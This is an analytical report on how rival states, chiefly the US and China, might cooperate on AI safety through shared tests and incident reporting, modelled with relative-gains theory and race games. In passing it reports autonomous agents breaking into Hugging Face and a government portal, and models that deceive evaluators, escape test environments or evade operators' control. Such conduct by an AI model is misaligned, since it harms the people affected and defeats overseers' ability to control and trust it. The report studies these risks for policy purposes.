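# When rival states cooperate on AI safety: strategic self-interest, joint technical standards and early results

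## The choice that rival states face

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. The United States and China build the most advanced systems, and each regards them as a source of economic and military strength. But a dangerous system in either country can hurt the other. Rival states that cooperate on AI safety try to reduce such dangers while they continue to compete. The theory behind this cooperation applies to any two states that compete and distrust each other.

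A government might receive a proposal from its rival that companies in both countries put every powerful new model through the same test for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. The test might measure whether the model can help a user design a new pathogen and whether it evades its operators' control. Governments are already discussing something similar. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state agency Sputnik reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, likens such tests to crash tests for cars, but adds that AI tests in both countries are still immature and mostly not standardized, and that models change after release in ways cars do not. The government would therefore be agreeing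 to an imperfect test alongside a rival it does not trust, and no court could make either one keep its word.

### Which dangers need the rival's help

Domestic law can address much of the harm that AI can do. A government worried about unlabelled AI-generated video, or about what a chatbot tells its users, can regulate whoever offers the service on its territory. China's binding rules on content, user protection and labelling, for example, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Those rules work about as well whether or not the United States has similar ones.

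Criminals and terrorists can use a model from either country against targets in both, so a weak safeguard in one country is a problem for the other. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that the two governments may be deploying malware against each other, but neither wants "random people on the street doing it".

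Accidents also cross borders, as they did in 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts how nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The most extreme danger is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Chinese officials now describe this danger in terms familiar to American researchers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments and improve themselves. The framework is guidance and not law, as Zhao points out, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of what Chinese companies must do.

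An attack ordered by the rival government also crosses the border, but it is not a shared risk, because one side expects to gain from it. A common test would do little to prevent such an attack. A government that worries mainly about this danger will see little value in the proposal, with good reason given its priorities.

### From shared words to verified limits

Adopting the same test is a modest form of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines *coordination* as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals independently and in parallel, and *collaboration* as pursuing shared goals jointly. *Cooperation* covers both. The paper's example of coordination is the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024, which affirmed common intentions but set up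 no joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together. Scholars do not agree on these terms, but under the paper's definitions, two governments that each run the same test at home are coordinating. They are collaborating if their experts meet to test a model together, and they will learn much more about each other that way.

A joint technical standard is an agreed way to name, measure, test or report something about AI systems. Such standards vary widely in what they require.

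| Kind of standard | What the two states agree on | What each state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The meaning of terms such as "AI incident" | Use the terms the same way in its own rules and reports |
| Common test protocol | How to test a model for a given danger | Run the test at home, without having to show anyone the outcome |
| Incident-reporting threshold | How grave an incident must be before one government warns the other | Learn of incidents from its own companies and pass on the grave ones |
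| Exchange of results | Which findings each shows the other | Reveal something about what its models can do |
| Verified limits | A ceiling, for instance on the computing power behind one model, and a way to check it | Hold back, and let the rival check |

This order is approximate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for warning each other. That could take new law, whereas the two governments can exchange the results of one harmless test at a meeting. States can also study a limit without committing to follow it. Bucknall and colleagues judge joint research on verification methods less risky than joint work on evaluations, even though verified limits are the most demanding kind of standard.

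Commentators who favour talks disagree about how far the talks should go. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want experts to exchange testing protocols and ways of reducing risk, without any bargaining. They argue against the former US official Chris McGuire, whose aims include agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities.

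### The state's ledger

Suppose the government cares only about its own interests. It can set the gains from a standard against the costs, and it should join if

**F + W > G + K + C**

*F* is the fall in the state's own expected loss from AI disasters, and *W* is the work it saves by sharing the job. On the other side, *G* is the harm to the state from the rival's relative gain, *K* is the harm from leaked knowledge, and *C* is the expected harm from the rival's cheating.

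Expected loss is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do to this state, excluding damage to others. *F* also counts only what the joint standard adds. If a state would test its own models just as strictly without the standard, that testing adds nothing to its *F*, which then comes from safer models on the rival's side or from a better test than its own experts could have written alone. This limit is easy to overlook, and it weakens the case for many proposals.

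Savings are probably the smallest factor in the choice. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Castro (2025) notes that both countries already pay for research on how models fail and how to stress-test them. Joint work could reduce this duplication without shared rules. But joint projects can disappoint. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, the fusion project that rival powers fund together, which is nine years behind schedule.

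The rival's relative gain is where the sharpest disagreements lie. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a state's security as its own capability minus the rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient", ψ:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

If ψ is zero, the state does not mind what the rival gains. If ψ is one, an advance that helps both equally is worth nothing to the state, and if ψ is above one, such an advance is a loss. Safety work can produce advances of this kind because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and argues that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. In the ledger's terms, he expects *F* to be large and *G* small.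 A reader with a high enough ψ could accept his percentages and still not want adversaries to use the technique.

A test can leak its designers' knowledge, so Singer would have each side withhold the methods it uses to make models disclose sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Bucknall and colleagues describe a form of cheating in which a rival helps to build a verification tool and hides a backdoor in it, so that it can later feign compliance. The harm from cheating depends on what the honest state gave up in reliance on the deal. A government loses little if it ran a test it wanted to run anyway, but it may lose a great deal if it paused its best project for two years.

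Some invented figures show how the terms interact. Suppose a government puts the chance of a grave AI disaster at 4 percent over ten years and the damage to itself at 1,000 units, an expected loss of 40. A standard that cuts the chance to 3 percent gives an *F* of 10. With savings of 1, the government should join as long as the three costs together stay below 11. Suppose its rival expects the same damage, savings and proportional cut, but puts the chance of disaster at 0.4 percent. Its *F* is 1, and it should refuse once the costs pass 2. The two governments may be equally hostile and equally well informed about each other, and differ only in how likely they think a disaster is.

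The least demanding standard is not always the best choice. A shared glossary reveals almost nothing to a rival, but it prevents very little harm by itself. A verified limit could prevent much more, but a state would also lose more if it misjudged its rival.

### Three games

So far this report has treated the rival's conduct as fixed. In reality the rival weighs its own gains and losses, and what each side should do depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. It gives each side a *payoff* for every combination of choices, a number that represents how much that side values the result. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be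 together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one they will choose.

For AI, the usual choice is between *racing*, which means developing as fast as possible, and *restraint*, which means slowing or pausing so that safety work keeps up. In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each state ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as follows:

race alone > both restrain > both race > restrain alone

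*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models choose in strategic situations, includes one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. If only the rival accelerates development, its drone swarms outmatch the minister's piloted aircraft, while the minister's side gains a decisive edge if it accelerates alone. Each side therefore does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is a race, even though both sides would prefer mutual limits.

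Exchange the two best outcomes and the game becomes a **stag hunt**, or trust dilemma:

both restrain > race alone > both race > restrain alone

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, risks war with its rival, loss of control of the AI and the overthrow of its own political order. A state would therefore hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but build if it expected the rival to build. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the difficulty is for each state to be confident enough that the other will hold back.

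The coffee shops are a **battle of the sexes**. Here the choice is over whose standard to use:

both use ours > both use theirs > no common standard

Two governments may both want a shared test for dangerous behaviour while each prefers the version its own companies already follow. They then argue over which version to adopt, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by leaving, so the agreement needs little policing. Bucknall and colleagues observe that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, though they regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

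Each game requires a different remedy. States in a battle of the sexes need to bargain over terms. In a stag hunt they need assurance, and Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can supply it without changing anyone's payoffs, because a state that sees the other keeping the deal has no reason to break it. In a prisoner's dilemma, states need both verification and something that leaves them worse off if they cheat, such as a penalty or the loss of future cooperation.

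Much of the dispute over AI cooperation is about which game the states are playing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, states that it is a prisoner's dilemma, which is a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce a deal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* derives the same game from a security formula that has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides. Katzke and Futerman include such a disaster and arrive at a stag hunt. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies but think their results might extend to the United States and China. They find that the level of disaster risk determines whether racing, restraint or either one can be an equilibrium. A government may also prefer a race by both to restraint by both, an ordering known as Deadlock, in which case there is no mutual restraint worth negotiating.

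A risk alone rarely determines which game rival states are playing. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. Of these entries, 604 involved real strategic interaction, and they fitted three games each on average. The matching was deliberately generous, so the count is only weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the game depends on what the players want and fear, which a description of the risk does not reveal. Two governments may also play different games at once, such as a battle of the sexes over vocabulary and a prisoner's dilemma over limits.

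There are five competing views of what a rival state should do. Sceptics hold that rivals care so much about relative power that little cooperation can survive beyond a channel for emergencies. A second camp replies that if states fear a shared disaster enough, restraint becomes each state's best choice, even without goodwill. Sheehan defends what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each state makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and uses talks to compare methods and learn what the other is doing. Supporters of joint technical standards think that narrow agreements on definitions, tests and reporting can reduce shared dangers while conceding little. Those who stress early results want a small, visible success first, hoping it will make larger steps possible. In 2024, for example, analysts told Axios that an initial win could lead to joint safety exercises.

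## The case that rivalry leaves little room for cooperation

Sceptics point out that no court or government stands above states to enforce their promises, a condition scholars of international relations call *anarchy*. *Realists*, who treat anarchy as the central fact of world politics, conclude that each state must look after its own strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that even a state that wants to be safe rather than to dominate has reason to watch a rival's growing power, because threats can appear without warning and help may not come.

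### Why a state may refuse a good deal

Under anarchy, a government has to worry that its rival will cheat, and also that the rival will keep its word but gain more from the deal. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made the second worry central to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a reply to scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod. They accepted that anarchy makes cooperation hard but thought international institutions could help states achieve it. Grieco thought this too hopeful because, on the realist view, anarchy makes states less willing to cooperate even where their interests overlap.

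States, in his phrase, are "defensive positionalists". Each wants above all to stop others from improving their position relative to its own. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state will turn down even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more. Today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, and it would then have the extra strength that the deal gave it. Grieco expressed the idea as a formula for a state's utility, meaning the value that it places on an outcome:

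utility = own payoff − *k* × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

The coefficient *k* measures how sensitive the state is to a gap. Grieco held that it is always above zero, even between allies.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, which reflects a similar worry. Suppose a common test protocol is worth +2 to one state and +3 to its rival. If ψ is 1, the first state's security changes by 2 − 3 = −1, so it refuses, even though it would gain from the protocol in absolute terms. If ψ is 0.5, the change is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so it signs. It refuses whenever ψ is above two thirds. Under Grieco's formula, the same protocol is worth 2 − *k*, so the state refuses when *k* is above 2.

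Neither state cheats in this example, so better inspection would not help. In the previous section's ledger, the rival's relative gain (*G*) is enough to make a state reject the protocol even if the expected harm from cheating (*C*) is zero. Dividing the gains differently might help. If the two states could rewrite the protocol so that each gained 2.5, a state with any ψ below one would accept it. But they would first have to agree on what the protocol was worth to each of them, and each would have a reason to understate its own benefit.

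### A lead that might settle the contest

Relative gains matter more when the stakes are higher, and many people expect AI to raise them. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI that automates labour could become the main source of a country's economic competitiveness, and military AI could let one state dominate its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that the United States should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It says supporters of racing assume that AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security and prosperity depend on who obtains it, and that some other state is racing already or soon will be. On these assumptions, a government should avoid rules or voluntary limits that slow its own developers, and a delay of a few months under a joint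 standard is a serious loss even if the rival honours the standard.

Current and former officials make less sweeping versions of the argument. After the US and Chinese leaders met in September 2026, Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council, said the meeting's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasoned that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still saw some use in dialogue, as a way for both governments to understand the risks and as a confidence-building measure.

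Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that he said an agreement to keep people involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". These positions are compatible because a realist can accept a rule that binds both sides and gives neither a lead. On this view, rivals can hope for little more than agreements of that kind.

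American export controls fit the theory too. The US government bars US companies from selling their best AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the restrictions, including those on renting computing power abroad. The companies lose sales, a cost a government might accept to keep a rival behind. But the controls do not prove that ψ is high, because a government that cared only about its own safety might also withhold the chips if it expected China to use them for cyberattacks against it.

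### A race in which safety is a handicap

The argument so far explains why rivals may turn down an agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show what could happen if they have none. They model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the teams can stand for states. Each team has a *capability* and chooses a level of *safety* between zero, which means no precautions, and one, which means every precaution. Safety slows a team down, so

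score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety is 0.8, the project has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

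Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If both take every precaution, a safety level of 1, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2. B can overtake A by lowering its safety to just under 0.7. A can respond by lowering its own, and the two keep cutting until B has nothing more to gain. At full enmity, this happens when A's safety has fallen to 0.3. B could then draw level only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain, and B regards disaster as no better than losing. A still wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

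If enmity is 0.5, A's safety settles at 0.6. B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win. It can expect just as much from letting A finish, because A has a 60 percent chance of success and A's success is worth half as much to B as its own. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of one.

This result gives policymakers who want to stay ahead a respectable argument. A leader can be careful only when its rival is far behind. On that reasoning, a government that cares about safety should try to widen its lead and be wary of any joint project that narrows it.

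### Why more knowledge can be dangerous

Teams A and B knew each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no one's. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

If nobody knows anything, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal:

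*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of one

A team that knows only its own capability chooses more safety the more capable it is, because it expects to win anyway. For two teams, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
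| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. When ability matters a good deal (μ = 2), openness, where teams know both capabilities, is more dangerous than secrecy, where each team knows only its own. Under secrecy, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and since the stronger team wins, both teams must be weak. Under openness, the winner takes large risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong, and this happens more often. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and skimping on safety gives a large advantage, openness is safer than secrecy.

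More teams usually make matters worse. With a μ of 2, full enmity and no information, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The risk from a joint standard depends on what the two sides reveal. If both governments publish how capable their best models are, they could learn that they are nearly level, and each might then take less care over safety. A shared method for finding faults need not reveal who is ahead. The model is limited as evidence against agreements because it gives the teams no way to make one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they also warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

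### How much the lead decides

In that model the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep capability, safety and enmity but turn a higher score into better odds. The odds depend on *decisiveness*, *m*:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score))

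If A leads by 0.3, it wins 57 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 95 percent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. States that see each other's capability may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut corners. In a highly decisive race, the second effect can outweigh the first, because a small sacrifice of safety can determine who wins. When luck plays a larger part, the same sacrifice does little to improve a state's chances, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In one set of simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, the safer option switches when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6. Nobody knows the corresponding number for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness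 to be low early on, when researchers are unsure what will work, and higher near the end, so the case for sharing this information may weaken as the technology matures.

They illustrate the argument with past races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush, but it sped up the satellite race. Sputnik, also launched in October 1957, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then made the American satellite programme urgent, and the United States launched its first satellite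 four months after Sputnik.

These cases make the mechanism easier to believe but hardly test it, because they were chosen to fit the model, with roughly one for each combination of gap and information. The missile case also shows a rapid build-up rather than engineers skipping precautions. The atomic bomb fits the model more closely. American scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and the United States went ahead with its first test although some of them still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

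Enmity can come from what rivals are competing for as well as from an old quarrel. Even bitter rivals take few risks over a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race does them little harm. If governments believe that AI will settle the balance of power, that belief itself raises the danger. Rivals also invest less in safety when the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. That scenario fits AI better than a race in which only the winner ever deploys anything.

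The argument for a wide lead may also not hold when rivals are very hostile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds off unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an analysis by Stafford and colleagues as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If the sceptics are right that enmity between the United States and China is high, a growing American lead could make China more willing to deploy AI before learning to make it safe.

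### What the critics of relative gains reply

Grieco's critics accept that states care about their relative position but dispute how often this blocks a deal. Snidal (1991) argues that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but has a much weaker effect when there are more, because a state that stays out may fall behind everyone who joins. Suppose a third competitor stays outside the protocol worth +2 to one state and +3 to its rival, and gains nothing. The first state then loses ground to its rival but gains ground on the third. If it compares its gain with the average for the other two, which is 1.5, it comes out ahead and signs.

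This argument is less helpful for AI, because a government in Washington or Beijing may not care much about gaining ground on a distant third. The two-state case, where Snidal concedes that concern about relative gains can impede cooperation, is probably the better description. Having more competitors would also have a drawback, since it usually makes the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

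Snidal also argues that relative gains matter much less if the states did not start in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, as an invented example, that they start in a stag hunt where mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 1. If ψ times the other side's payoff is subtracted from each payoff, mutual restraint becomes 4 − 4ψ and racing alone becomes 3 − ψ. Once ψ passes one third, each state would rather race alone than share in mutual restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead, this happens only when ψ passes seven ninths. Snidal's argument is therefore strongest where both states see a great deal to gain from mutual restraint.

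Robert Powell asked in 1991 when a state that cares only about its own wealth would have to worry about a rival's, rather than assuming that states want relative gains. In his model, states first decide how far to cooperate and later decide whether to fight. If states would lose little by fighting, the one that gained more can use its advantage to attack, so the other refuses any deal that would leave it behind. An unequal deal can go ahead if fighting would do so much damage that neither would attack. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which recommends Powell's work, notes that when China keeps land that India claims, India has less of it, whatever goodwill follows. A contest over how to divide one good is always about relative gains, but a fall in the risk of a shared disaster is different because one side can have it without taking it from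 the other.

On Powell's account, a government should ask whether the rival's gains from each standard would help it use force. An agreed definition of an "AI incident" would help little, but detailed results from a test of how well models break into computer networks might help a good deal. Nuclear weapons make open war between the United States and China ruinous, which should leave more room for deals that benefit one side more than the other. A sceptic can answer that cyberattacks are far less dangerous to the attacker than war and that advanced AI may weaken nuclear deterrence. This is a serious objection, but it applies to particular capabilities rather than to cooperation in general.

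Lieshout faults Grieco for leaving out the comparison a state should make between a deal and what will happen if it refuses. A state that faces certain destruction by a third power will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Lieshout also shows that Grieco's formula allows some deals that his stated rule forbids. Under the rule, a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, so it should decline a deal that brings it 25 and its partner 60. The formula instead subtracts the gap in gains, weighted by *k*, from the state's own gain. With a *k* of 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts.

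### A disaster that hurts both sides equally

Lieshout's third power could be an AI disaster rather than a state. Suppose a disaster would cost each rival 100 units. A state with a ψ of one counts its rival's loss as an equal gain, so it is indifferent to the disaster, and a state with a higher ψ would welcome it. No real government is like this. Even McGuire and Bessent see value in some agreement or dialogue with China, and neither would accept the loss of American cities because Chinese cities were gone too.

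The same arithmetic raises a problem for the claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue there that alignment work, which keeps AI systems doing what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each state cuts it to the lowest workable level. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 3 by racing and 2 by showing restraint. With a ψ of 0.5, mutual racing gives each side 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and mutual restraint gives 2 − 1 = 1. Both states prefer mutual racing, so the game is Deadlock. The formula by itself produces a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above one, and a state with such a ψ would welcome a disaster that hurt both sides equally. Getting a prisoner's dilemma between believable states requires adding the harm from unsafe AI, which the formula omits.

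Grieco's own formula doesn't have this problem. An equal loss leaves the gap between the two states unchanged but lowers the first term by the full 100, so his realist state fears a shared disaster as much as any other state does. His *k* is equivalent to a ψ of *k*/(1 + *k*), which is always below one. A state with a *k* of 3 refuses the protocol worth +2 and +3, since 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. But if the protocol also lowers the risk of a shared disaster by an amount worth 5 to each side, the payoffs become 7 and 8, and the state signs because its utility is 7 − 3 × 1 = 4. A state with a ψ of one would still refuse, because 7 − 8 = −1, and would do so however much the protocol reduced the shared risk.

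## The case that fear of shared disaster makes restraint self-interested

Some scholars argue that fear of a disaster that would strike both sides is enough to make restraint the selfish choice, even for a state that resents every gain its rival makes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the familiar defence of racing that they are answering: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. This defence assumes that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but that depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with the rewards of winning.

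### How much fear is enough

In an example with invented numbers, two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 1, such as the economic and military lead that the most advanced AI might bring. If both show restraint or both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 0.5. If only one races, it wins the whole prize and its rival gets nothing.

Racing can also cause a disaster, which wipes out the prize and costs each state *C*. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if one state races, 25 percent if both do and zero if neither does. The unit for *C* is the prize, so a state with a *C* of 3 thinks that a disaster would be three times as bad as victory would be good. Each state's payoffs are then:

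| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.375 − 0.25*C* |

A lone racer, for example, has an 85 percent chance of winning 1 and a 15 percent chance of losing *C*.

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is greater than 0.5, or when *C* is below 2.33. If the rival races, joining in is better when 0.375 − 0.25*C* is greater than −0.15*C*, or when *C* is below 3.75. So if *C* is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If *C* is between 2.33 and 3.75, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state wants to do what its rival does. If *C* is above 3.75, a state should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would raise the chance of disaster by ten percentage points,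 which outweighs gaining half a prize.

In the stag hunt, a state has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. At a *C* of 3, mutual restraint is worth 0.5, racing alone 0.4, a race by both −0.375 and restraint alone −0.45. If *p* is the probability of restraint by the rival, holding back is the better choice when

0.5*p* − 0.45(1 − *p*) > 0.4*p* − 0.375(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 0.1*p* > 0.075(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above about 43 percent. The state can therefore do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. The minimum *p* falls quickly as the disaster gets worse, from 83 percent at a *C* of 2.5 to about 13 percent at a *C* of 3.5.

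These results depend heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster were 15 percent whether one state raced or both did. Against a racing rival, a state would then face the same danger whatever it chose, and by racing it would at least have a chance of the prize. Holding back alone would never be in its interest, however terrible the disaster. A stag hunt would still begin at a *C* of 2.33, but a state with a *C* of 3 would need to be 81 percent confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 43 percent.

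### A leader and a laggard

Real rivals are seldom level. Roussel and colleagues model a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve the interests of both. Each state either pauses, which means taking every precaution, or races. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control, which costs both states *C*. A safe win is worth 1. Besides *C*, the model has three variables:

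- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the Frontrunner's lead. Racing is worth an extra 0.15 on the same scale.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, so *W* plays much the same part as enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness (*m*) in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and the odds of winning follow the same formula. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

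Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above the first, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the other, it pauses even if its rival races. Let *q* be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. The thresholds are

pauses if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1

pauses even if the rival races: *C* ≥ 0.85 × *W* × *q* × (e^*B* − 1) / 0.15 − 1

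A state that expects to lose has a high *q* and therefore high thresholds: it takes a worse prospective disaster to make it pause. The formulas give these values:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal states, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
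| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any *C* | 1.35 |
| Laggard in the same contest | 3.56 | 16.38 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In *Trust*, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in a stag hunt. In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause. In *Subversion*, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races to overtake it. The equal states in the top row are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.59, in Trust when it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher.

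With a lead of 0.2, Preemption ends at 1.35, Subversion covers the range from there to 3.56, and Safe Harmony begins above that. Trust disappears, because by the time the Laggard is willing to match a pause, the Frontrunner will pause whatever the Laggard does. The lead makes the Frontrunner easier to persuade, which gives some support to those who want a wide lead for safety, but it makes the Laggard harder to persuade. At a *C* of 2.5, two equal states could settle on a mutual pause if each expected it of the other, whereas with the lead, the Laggard races.

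The model supports a moratorium less than it appears to, because it lets a state that pauses still win. With equal states and a σ of 0.1, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18 percent chance of finishing first, so pausing in the model is closer to careful development than to a halt. If a paused state could not win, pausing against a racing rival would make nobody safer, because the danger in this model comes only from the winner's AI. No value of *C* would then justify pausing alone, and the right-hand column of the table would be empty. A mutual pause could still be justified, but equal states would need a *C* of 2.33 rather than 1.59.

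The 15 percent is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38 to 51 percent put the chance of disasters this grave at 10 percent or more. They acknowledge that median forecasts for human extinction are closer to 5 percent. The model depends on how much of the risk a pause would remove, and none of the survey results they cite measures that. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, equal states would need a *C* of 2.93 before they would match a rival's pause.

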